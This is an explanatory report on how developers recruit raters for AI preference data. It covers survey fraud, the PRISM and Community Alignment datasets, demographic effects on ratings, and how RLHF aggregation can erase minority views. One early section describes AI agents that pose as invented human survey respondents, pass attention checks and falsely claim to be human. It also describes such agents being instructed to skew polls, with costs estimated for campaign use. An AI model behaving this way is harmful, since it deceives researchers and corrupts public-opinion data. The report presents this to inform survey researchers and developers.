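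The same group could try to influence the questions, or the instructions that raters follow. According to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a project manager or the client paying for the data often chooses which values the labels reflect, rather than the people doing the labelling. Persuading that person to add a sentence to the guidelines could change every rater's judgements, while a campaign among the raters would have to win them over one by one. Olson's argument applies here too, because an industry can afford to lobby an AI company and the industry's customers usually don't bother. Developers mostly keep their guidelines private, so outsiders would struggle to notice this influence.

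### Automated respondents

With AI, one person can pose as many respondents in an online panel. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes surveys while playing an invented person with a given age, income and education. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. When asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if an AI, it always typed 17. It could also shift a poll's result when instructed to. Westwood, a political scientist, urged researchers to reconsider their reliance on online samples that anyone can join.

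To estimate how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the same survey on seven online platforms and with 211 people in person (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*). They used five tests that AI agents often fail and people rarely do, such as checks for unnatural typing. In person, 2.4% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's MTurk. The Prolific figure did not differ significantly from the in-person one. Each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, and some of those who failed could be people who pasted in text.

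Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and later ones exaggerate the danger and confuse different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific and reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found text probably written by AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of the 400 from a thirteenth. Like the 6% and 41% above, these results show that the problem varies greatly between suppliers. Prolific's two good results concern whole surveys completed by AI or answers pasted from it, so they don't rule out people asking a chatbot for advice and typing the reply themselves.

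So far, the people who use these agents seem to be participants trying to earn a few dollars with less effort, as *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes them. They can still skew the results. When the seven-platform survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed.

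A campaign would be more dangerous. In the seven-platform study, the only agent that was never caught had a designer who knew all the tests. It cost $6.23 per survey, and the surveys paid participants $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. But a campaign with the $4.2 million that Broadband for America spent could buy over 670,000 responses at that price. The main obstacle would be getting that many accounts past a platform's identity checks, and the researchers thought the stricter platforms' enrolment procedures would stop people from running agents in bulk.

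Random invitation removes most of this risk because AI agents can't add themselves to the sample. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the threat is much greater where an AI can opt into a sample than where researchers choose the participants beforehand. An invited person can still hand the task to a chatbot, but that affects one response rather than thousands. Two long-running American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, also interview people face to face, which makes AI respondents almost impossible. A developer could collect comparisons the same way, but it would get far fewer for the same money.

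## What changes when raters are sampled to match the population?

Recruiting raters who match a census costs more than counting clicks, so developers will want to know whether it leads to a better model. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM partly to answer this question. They found that the choice of raters affects which model ranks highest, and that larger matched groups mostly pick models that suit more people. But they matched their British and American raters on only three traits and did not train a model. Other researchers have studied how well such traits predict people's ratings, and one team has trained models on the ratings of separate groups.

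### How the PRISM ratings were collected

In November and December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey for PRISM about themselves and how they think a chatbot should behave. Of these, 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with language models. Both parts together took 70 minutes on average, and participants earned £9 an hour. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something tied to their values, and two about something that people around them disagree on. PRISM therefore contains many conversations about abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. When participants could choose any subject, they more often asked about recipes, travel or popular culture.

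At the start of a conversation, up to four of the 21 models answered the participant's message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. OpenAI had given its InstructGPT contractors detailed instructions, but Kirk and colleagues did not define a good answer, because they wanted people's own opinions. Unlike a simple choice, a slider also records how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. However, one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

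About two thirds of the fluent English speakers on Prolific lived in the US or Britain, and all the eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. To stop a few countries from filling most of the places, the researchers ran 33 recruitment studies, nearly all limited to one country. They divided the places among world regions and balanced women and men where they could. Outside the US and Britain, no country had more than 100 places. The final census-matched samples had 386 people in the US and 341 in Britain.

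Even these samples did not match the census very closely. Prolific matched age, gender and ethnicity one at a time, so the share of women and the share of Black people could both be right while the share of Black women was wrong. When places for a group, such as people over 65, took too long to fill, Prolific gave them to people from other groups. The American sample had too many White and middle-aged people.

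Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this afterwards by selecting participants so that the combinations of traits also matched. This cut the eligible American sample from 297 people to 230 and the British one from 283 to 243, and some groups were still off by about seven percentage points. A sample of 300 can't match a census exactly, since it would have to include, for example, 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24. The researchers also had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to select. They noted that removing people to match the census better on these three traits shrinks the sample, which probably makes it less representative on traits nobody measured.

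### Letting a small group choose for everyone

The researchers wanted to know how feedback from one group affects people who gave none. Ideally, they would have trained a model on the ratings of, say, 100 American men and then measured how well it suited American women. They considered this beyond the scope of the project, so they let groups choose among the 21 finished models instead. The experiment had four steps:

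1. They drew a group at random from the American participants. In four versions, the group was 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the matched sample. In three others, it was 100 people who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 or over.
2. They averaged the ratings that the group's members had given each model in the opening round. The model with the highest average won.
3. They treated the winner as the only model available to everyone, and calculated its average rating among the whole American sample, people who weren't men, people who weren't White, and people under 45. They called this average the group's welfare.
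4. They repeated the draw many times and compared how often each kind of group chose a model with low welfare.

They also ran the experiment with a second measure of welfare, how often people picked the model when it was one of those they saw. This avoids the problem that people use the slider differently. The results were similar, as they were with the British sample.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. One reason is that participants rated only about 14 of the 21 models on average, so about six people in a group of ten rated any given model, compared with about 63 in a group of 100. If people's ratings of a model typically differ from its average by 25 points, the average of six ratings would typically be off by about 10 points, and the average of 63 by about 3. If the best models are only a few points apart, which one a group of ten chooses will depend largely on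 luck.

Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than groups of 100 matched to the population. The men's choices were also more likely to leave welfare below any given minimum. Sampling raters from only one group tended to leave people outside it worse off.

The all-White groups were an exception in one respect. They seemed to do better than the matched groups for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't White. It is surprising that a less representative group could choose better for everyone, and Kirk and colleagues do not explain it. Some invented ratings show how it could happen:

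| | White people (75%) | Others (25%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 55 | 66.25 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Model A counts as the better choice for the population because its average is slightly higher. It leads by only 1.25 points in a matched group, which chance can easily reverse, and by 5 points in an all-White group. If chance typically shifts the gap between the models by 4 points, matched groups pick A about 62% of the time and all-White groups about 89%. The models that all-White groups pick average 66.1 across the whole population, compared with 65.8 for the matched groups' picks. Among people who aren't White, however, they average only 56.1, compared with 58.8.

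In this example, the matched groups protect the minority partly by accident, because they pick B only when their ratings happen not to show A's small lead. A much larger matched group would pick A nearly every time. So simply averaging a representative sample's ratings can still select a model that suits a minority badly, and recruiting more people doesn't help.

No model was most people's first choice. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being chosen over three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of the other three more than half the time. The share who would put it first among all 21 models could only be lower.

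These results are weaker evidence about training than they might seem. The researchers plotted how welfare varied for each kind of group but gave no figure for how much worse the losing groups did, so the differences could be small. They also measured welfare among the same few hundred people they drew the groups from, so a matched group of 100 would contain around a third of the people it was choosing for. This favours larger matched groups. People in different groups also had different conversations, so the men may have chosen models that were good at the subjects they raised. Kirk and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate this from a real difference in taste.

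### Why the ranking differs from Chatbot Arena's

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models by how often each beat the others, and compared this ranking with one based on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) votes for the 14 models in both datasets. For each pair of models, they drew the same number of comparisons from each source, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the rankings varied by chance. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and some open models, such as Zephyr, did better.

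PRISM's and Chatbot Arena's rankings could differ because the raters were different, but the questions were different too. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask for more help with coding and other tasks, while PRISM's participants often asked about controversial subjects. In PRISM, Zephyr ranked high in conversations about controversies and much lower in conversations on any subject, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PRISM's participants were also paid to talk, while Chatbot Arena's visitors came to try out models. Because the raters, questions and incentives all differed, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in rankings comes from recruitment.

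The form of the answers also mattered. In PRISM, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 2.7 points higher. Refusals scored 9 points lower than other answers of similar length and format, and answers containing phrases such as "As an AI language model" scored 2.3 points lower. Participants may therefore have marked GPT models down for declining to give opinions, which matters less when someone asks for computer code. But all the measured features together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

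Model rankings in the PRISM dataset also changed with where participants came from. Mistral's 7B model, for example, rose seven places when only African participants were counted, and Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places among Asian ones. These shifts may be partly noise, because PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa, most of them in South Africa, and 60 born in Asia. In random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, almost any of the ten best models could come out near the top.

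### English speakers, short answers and finished models

PRISM has several other limits, most of which Kirk and colleagues discuss. About 99% of its text is in English, so it leaves out most of the world's chatbot users and can't show whether people judge answers differently in their own language. All participants were crowdworkers, and 84% had already used a language model, directly or in another product, probably a much larger share than among the public in late 2023. Participants might also have rated an offensive model highly because it was more fun to talk to.

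The models in PRISM date from 2023, and the researchers told them to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Many exceeded the limit, and the median answer was 71 words. Current models can write long reports and carry out tasks over many hours, and people may judge this work by quite different standards than they use for short answers. PRISM's findings about how people from different backgrounds disagree may stay relevant longer than its ranking of models.

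A more serious limit for developers is that the groups only chose among 21 finished models. A developer who trains on feedback can produce a model that answers differently from all of them, for example one that suits both groups fairly well. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters can change which model wins, but not how much that choice changes a model trained on their ratings.

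### Are age, gender and ethnicity the right categories?

PRISM's samples match the census on age, gender and ethnicity because Prolific offered samples matched on those traits, not because the traits divide people's opinions of chatbots. Kirk and colleagues suggest that future studies also consider politics, education and income. Matching on a trait helps only if people who differ on it rate answers differently.

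PRISM's survey answers suggest where such differences might appear. Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely on whether it should reflect their own values, and the average score there was 54. Their backgrounds also somewhat influenced what they discussed. The researchers tested relationships between traits and topics, and 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds also asked the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?"

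Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They paid 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany, to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness (recognising the user's feelings). The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the answers.

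The researchers then estimated how much each trait mattered with the others held constant. The extended version of their paper (2025) reports 14 comparisons, such as men with women, for each of the five qualities. Only seven of the 70 were statistically significant, though that is more than chance would explain. Men were less likely than women to see answers as toxic or stereotyped. Conservatives found the answers more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants differed from White participants in the same way. People in their fifties found the answers less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

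When Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers 18% less toxic, they are describing a difference in odds. If 50% of women agree that an answer is toxic, the odds are one to one. For otherwise similar men, the odds are 0.82 to one, so about 45% agree. By the same calculation, if 50% of White participants called an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

Differences of this size have little effect on an average. Suppose 70% of a developer's raters are men and the developer wants an even split. These raters would call the answer toxic 46.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a balanced group. Matching on gender would correct an error of about one percentage point. That could matter when two answers are almost tied, but it would not change the result of most comparisons.

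Gender also helps very little in predicting what a particular person will say. In this example, guessing "not toxic" for everybody is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each rater's gender doesn't improve on that, because women are evenly split and "not toxic" is already the best guess for men. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found something similar with real data in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. When they trained models to predict how individual people would judge toxic comments, adding each person's demographic traits did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

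In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained large language models to predict individual ratings in five tasks. Training improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned how particular raters behave. They learned little about how demographic traits relate to ratings. This is a reason to be wary of replacing human raters with a model told to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old conservative woman.

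People in the same group also disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within six groups, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and were 0.38 for both women and men.

Most datasets have too few ratings per answer to show whether groups disagree about it. The DICES dataset (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. More than 100 people judged the safety of each conversation in one set of 350, and the dataset records their backgrounds. The researchers designed it to treat disagreement as information about safety, not as error. A hundred raters are still too few to detect a small difference between groups on a single conversation. Detecting a gap of 45% against 50% with reasonable certainty takes about 1,600 people from each group, so researchers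 have to look for patterns across many conversations.

Demographic matching can still be useful. Predicting one person's rating is much harder than estimating an average, because most differences between individuals cancel out in a large sample, while a difference between groups doesn't. A gap of five percentage points between two groups' averages is real, even though it is a tiny part of the variation between people. Overall figures can also hide large differences on particular subjects. Speakers of African American Language, for example, may agree with everyone else about most answers and still be the only people who notice that a model misunderstands them.

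The evidence suggests that developers should choose which traits to match based on what the raters are judging. In Ali's data, gender mattered for ratings of toxicity but not emotional awareness, while political views mattered for emotional awareness but not toxicity. A developer could ask a small group of raters about many traits and attitudes, find which ones go with different ratings on a given subject, and match the main sample to the population on those. This would still miss traits that nobody thought to ask about. Inviting people at random covers these too, except to the extent that they affect who accepts.

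### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that PRISM's researchers had only approximated. They compared two groups at a time (women and men, liberals and conservatives, or White and Black participants) by training a separate copy of a model on the same number of ratings from each group. They used DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and repeated this with seven open models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The gender comparison used ratings of toxicity, and the other two used ratings of emotional awareness.

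GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored new answers from the trained models for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and judged whether each answer was emotionally aware. Across the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by about 5 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by nearly the same amount. All three differences were statistically significant. The effects were also specific to the quality being rated, so training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not significantly change emotional awareness.

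The researchers describe these differences as improvements, but the scores don't show which model suits people better. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. Perhaps ratings from people who are satisfied with most answers change a model less. Or GPT-4o-mini may judge emotional awareness more as White liberals do. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a check of 50 answers, but this doesn't show that Black participants would have agreed. A developer that maximised these scores would recruit only White liberal women, which would make its raters less representative.

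The size of the differences is also uncertain. Each participant rated five answers picked at random, so the groups mostly rated different answers. The study had only 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and there were 1,761 answers in total. The agreement among the seven models shows that the effect doesn't depend on the model, but because all seven learned from the same raters, it doesn't show that another 138 Black participants would have produced the same result. The researchers ran four experiments but never trained models on two random halves of the same group, which would have measured how much models differ by chance.

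The other experiments used the same raters but changed how their ratings were used. The table compares the effects on toxicity, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1. In the last comparison, the models also learned from ratings of emotional awareness. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

| Change | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
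| A five-point scale instead of two options | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

Replacing all the male raters with women had a smaller effect than any of the technical changes, even though it alters the sample much more than any correction to match a census would. Ali and colleagues conclude from the third comparison that disagreement between raters carries useful information. They may be right, but keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many examples. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging the ratings of each answer, which keeps some of the disagreement without adding examples, did almost as well.

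Like PRISM, the study does not fully represent a population. Only 19% of participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative, and only 4% were over 60. The prompts were all about gender, so men and women may have disagreed more than they would about most subjects. Or their differences may have been harder to see, since anyone would object to the most offensive answers.

The most useful next step would be to train models on the ratings of different groups, as Ali and colleagues did, and then ask new people from every group to rate all of the models, as PRISM's participants rated finished ones. If the new Black participants preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings, even though GPT-4o-mini scored it lower, that would be much better evidence that the choice of raters matters to the people who use the models.

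## What happens to minority views after a fair sample is drawn?

Suppose a developer invites people at random, nearly all of them accept, and they match the population on religion as well as on age and gender. A view that 40% of these raters hold can still vanish from the finished model. This can happen if none of the answers they see expresses it, or if the developer merges everyone's choices into one score and trains the model to maximise that score, which can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, but each has drawbacks.

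### Views that none of the answers express

Zhang and colleagues compared the replies people want with the replies models write, to find out how much the available answers restrict raters. They chose 60 prompts typical of everyday chatbot use, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt, they prepared three replies that reflected different values and added a fourth that Meta's Llama 3.3 model had written by default.

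Most of the prompts tested values on one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international poll. One scale runs from traditional values (religion and custom) to secular-rational values (reason and social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). Each of these prompts had a prepared reply for each end of the scale and one for the middle.

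YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the study. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, professionally translated into the local languages, and picked a favourite reply to each. The replies were scored on two scales, one from traditional (0) to secular-rational (1) and the other from survival (0) to self-expression (1), with balanced replies counting as 0.5. A person's score on each scale was the average for the replies they chose. In every country people's scores clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial share of people fell on each side of both scales.

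The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which way each reply leaned. In English, almost all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. To measure the mismatch, the researchers took the lowest score any model got on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

This figure is rough. Each person's score is based on only about seven choices per scale, so chance spreads people out more than it spreads the models. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama reply, which may make people look further from the models than they are. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the prepared replies. These weaknesses probably don't explain the main result, that people centred on the balanced replies while the models all leaned the same way. The models leaned less in French,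 Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some of them shifted toward traditional and survival values. Developers collect most preference data in English, where the models leaned most.

The lean carries over to the candidate answers, which developers usually draw from a model independently of one another. Zhang and colleagues drew four replies to each prompt this way. Averaged across the models, at least one reply expressed traditional values for only 15% of the prompts, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 15% would mean that about 4% of replies are traditional, and a developer would have to draw 23 replies to have a 60% chance of getting one. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not reliably help, presumably because it changed the wording of the replies and not their values.

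The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, which makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set of candidates. They asked a single model to write all four replies at once, with an instruction that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of prompts with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

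The researchers also tested whether a model can learn a view from such data. They used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose the reply closer to one set of values, such as traditional ones. When the candidate replies were drawn independently, even from 21 different models, training on these choices barely changed the model. Its replies fitted the chosen values better than the original model's only about half the time. When one model wrote the candidates together, the trained model did better around 70% to 90% of the time.

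Every simulated rater held the same view, which is the most extreme case possible, and the model still hardly learned it from ordinary candidates. A perfect sample of real raters could not have done better. But GPT-4o also judged the final models, so the experiment shows only that training can pick up the view, not whether people who hold it would like the resulting model.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The raters were 3,603 people from the same five countries, recruited from a data-labelling platform rather than from the YouGov samples. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. The researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 raters, balanced within each country by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoided calling it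 representative because their YouGov samples matched the population on more traits.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Typical (median) comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When at least ten people rate the same prompt, researchers can see how much they disagree. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. In the first round of each conversation, three of the four replies came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was the model's default, so raters could still choose what an ordinary chatbot would have written.

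The method depends on which values the model treats as diverse. A view that the model leaves out will still be missing, and one that it can only caricature will lose because it is badly written. Even with the new instruction, 40% of prompts had no traditional reply. Where the replies do differ in values, raters will disagree more, and the developer has to combine their conflicting ratings into one training signal.

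### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose the sample is perfect, both replies to the grieving person are on offer, and 60% of raters choose the faith-based reply, A, over the secular one, B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model reproduces this split when it scores A higher than B by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405

The minority still affects the scores at this point, because the gap between A and B would be much larger if raters were nearly unanimous. It loses influence when the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength τ for drifting from its earlier version. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues give for the ideal result, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.405/τ), or 1.5^(1/τ). The table assumes that the model wrote A and B equally often before training.

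| Penalty strength τ | Replies that are A if raters split 60/40 | Replies that are A if raters split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The model's replies match the raters' opinions when the penalty is 1, but when it is 0.1 the secular reply almost disappears, although 40% of raters preferred it. In the last entry in the table, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that without a penalty the model always gives the reply preferred by a 51% majority. They call the near disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and note that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

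A penalty of 1 doesn't protect minorities in general, because the result also depends on the starting model. Suppose the model originally wrote the secular reply nine times out of ten, which is plausible given how far the models in Meta's study leaned. With a penalty of 1, training raises the share of faith-based replies only from 10% to 14%, even though 60% of raters prefer them. With a penalty of 0.1, the share rises to 87%. A penalty of about 0.16 would give 60%, but only for this prompt and starting model.

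In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with two small open models, the starting model usually put nearly all its probability on one of two randomly drawn replies. They suggest length could be the reason. Each piece of text a model adds multiplies the reply's probability by a number below 1, so a long reply is far less probable than a short one. This makes the result somewhat less alarming for minority views, because a model can express a secular view in thousands of texts, and one of them can be extremely unlikely while the view remains common.

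### What a single score leaves out

A penalty can preserve only the information in the score, which leaves out some of what raters know. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's religion. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary reward models rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

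Which answer wins can therefore depend on which others are offered. If the example included a third reply, a blunt secular one, the 60% might rank the faith-based reply first, the warm secular reply second and the blunt one last, while the 40% might rank the warm secular reply first, the blunt one second and the faith-based one last.

| Reply | Beats faith-based | Beats warm secular | Beats blunt secular | Average |
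|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-based | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm secular reply now scores highest, although 60% of raters prefer the faith-based one to it. If the developer removes the blunt reply, which nobody ranks first, the faith-based reply wins. The result would also have favoured the majority if the model had written two faith-based replies and one secular one. So even with a perfect sample, the winner depends partly on how many replies of each type the model happened to write.

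Raters could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the blunt reply to the warm one, the warm reply would win only 40% of its comparisons and the faith-based reply would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have an incentive to misreport, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and asks its mostly well-off customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four in five customers are well off and each loses 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Including the information raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points. But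 80% choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

If the low-income students gain only 1 point each, the average falls to −0.6 and leaving the information out becomes the better decision, but every comparison comes out the same as before. No training method can distinguish the two cases from these choices alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a more general form of this result. They also warn that the obvious correction, giving more weight to strong preferences, could give control to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

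Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this can reduce users' satisfaction. They allow for people choosing less consistently when they care less, so the data contain some information about strength of feeling. They define distortion as the best average satisfaction that any model could give users, divided by the average that a training method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible.

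Suppose the chatbot could also ask the grieving person what kind of support they want, a compromise that both groups would be fairly happy with.

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-based | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Secular | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Asks what would help | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |

If everybody picks whichever reply they value more, the faith-based reply wins the most comparisons, but the question is better on average. The distortion here is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and it can be much worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

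(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. With β = 5, a person picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks a reply worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 only 73% of the time. The formula gives 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the satisfaction that was possible, however many people take part.

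When β is large, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice this minimum. If the model also has to stay close to its starting version, their distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative from 2023, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. But this mix doesn't maximise protection for any particular group. In the compromise example, the faith-based reply beats both of the others, so Nash learning without a penalty would choose it every time and the 40% would get nothing they wanted.

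Asking each person for many comparisons could help, because a developer could work out how strongly someone feels from enough of their choices. But the developer would have to record who made each choice. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and Nash learning, which pool all the comparisons, have the same worst case even if each person answers several questions.

### Small groups lose the most

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied how pooling affects a group as its share of the raters falls. The earlier example, in which religious raters choose A 90% of the time and others choose it 20% of the time, gives a sense of the result. A reward model trained only on religious raters would score A 2.20 points higher than B, and one trained only on the others would score it 1.39 points lower. If 60% of raters are religious, a shared model scores A 0.49 points higher, which is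 1.9 points away from the non-religious raters' own model. If 90% are religious, the shared model scores A 1.59 points higher, and the distance grows to 3.0.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model always leaves a minority group with some minimum loss, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the sample shrinks. This "impossibility result", as they call it, shows that more data can't remove this loss, though it is unsurprising that one set of scores can't match two groups who disagree.

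They then tested it on a reward model for Tulu 2, an open model, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
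| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the minority made up a third of the raters, the reward model was already no better than guessing at predicting the minority's preferences. At one rater in eleven, it was wrong about them more often than right. The simulated groups were designed to have opposite tastes, and real groups mostly agree more than that, so these figures show what can happen on a divisive subject but not how often it does.

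### What the remedies cost

Suppose again that there are only two replies and each user wants one of them and gets nothing from the other. The table shows the share of users who get the reply they want under four rules for giving out replies, when 60% of users want A and when 99% do.

| Rule | 60/40: all users | 60/40: minority | 99/1: all users | 99/1: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's reply | 60% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
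| Give replies in proportion to opinion | 52% | 40% | 98% | 1% |
| Serve the worst-off group as well as possible | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guess each user's group, correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

No rule is best in every column, and the differences between the rules don't depend on how the developer recruited the raters. Researchers have built remedies that correspond to the last three rules.

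### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group and then improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The developer needs to know only the number of groups in advance. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test with simulated raters, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

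MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority and did the majority little harm. The researchers measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. In one pair of groups with a 10 to 1 split, it preferred the answers from ordinary RLHF in 55% of comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority, so the minority would have been better off without the training. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance.

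The groups' wishes may also have been easy to combine. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive, long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. But some wishes are incompatible, since a reply can't be both faith-based and secular. In those cases the rule doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so in the table 1% of users can halve everybody else's chance of getting what they want.

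Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult. A reward model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 points to every score in one group's model makes that group look better served without changing any prediction. A developer has to choose how to put the groups on the same scale, and that choice can determine which group the method protects. The method also needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them. Community Alignment and PRISM have such records, but Anthropic's public dataset, which many researchers still train on, does not.

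### Keeping a range of answers

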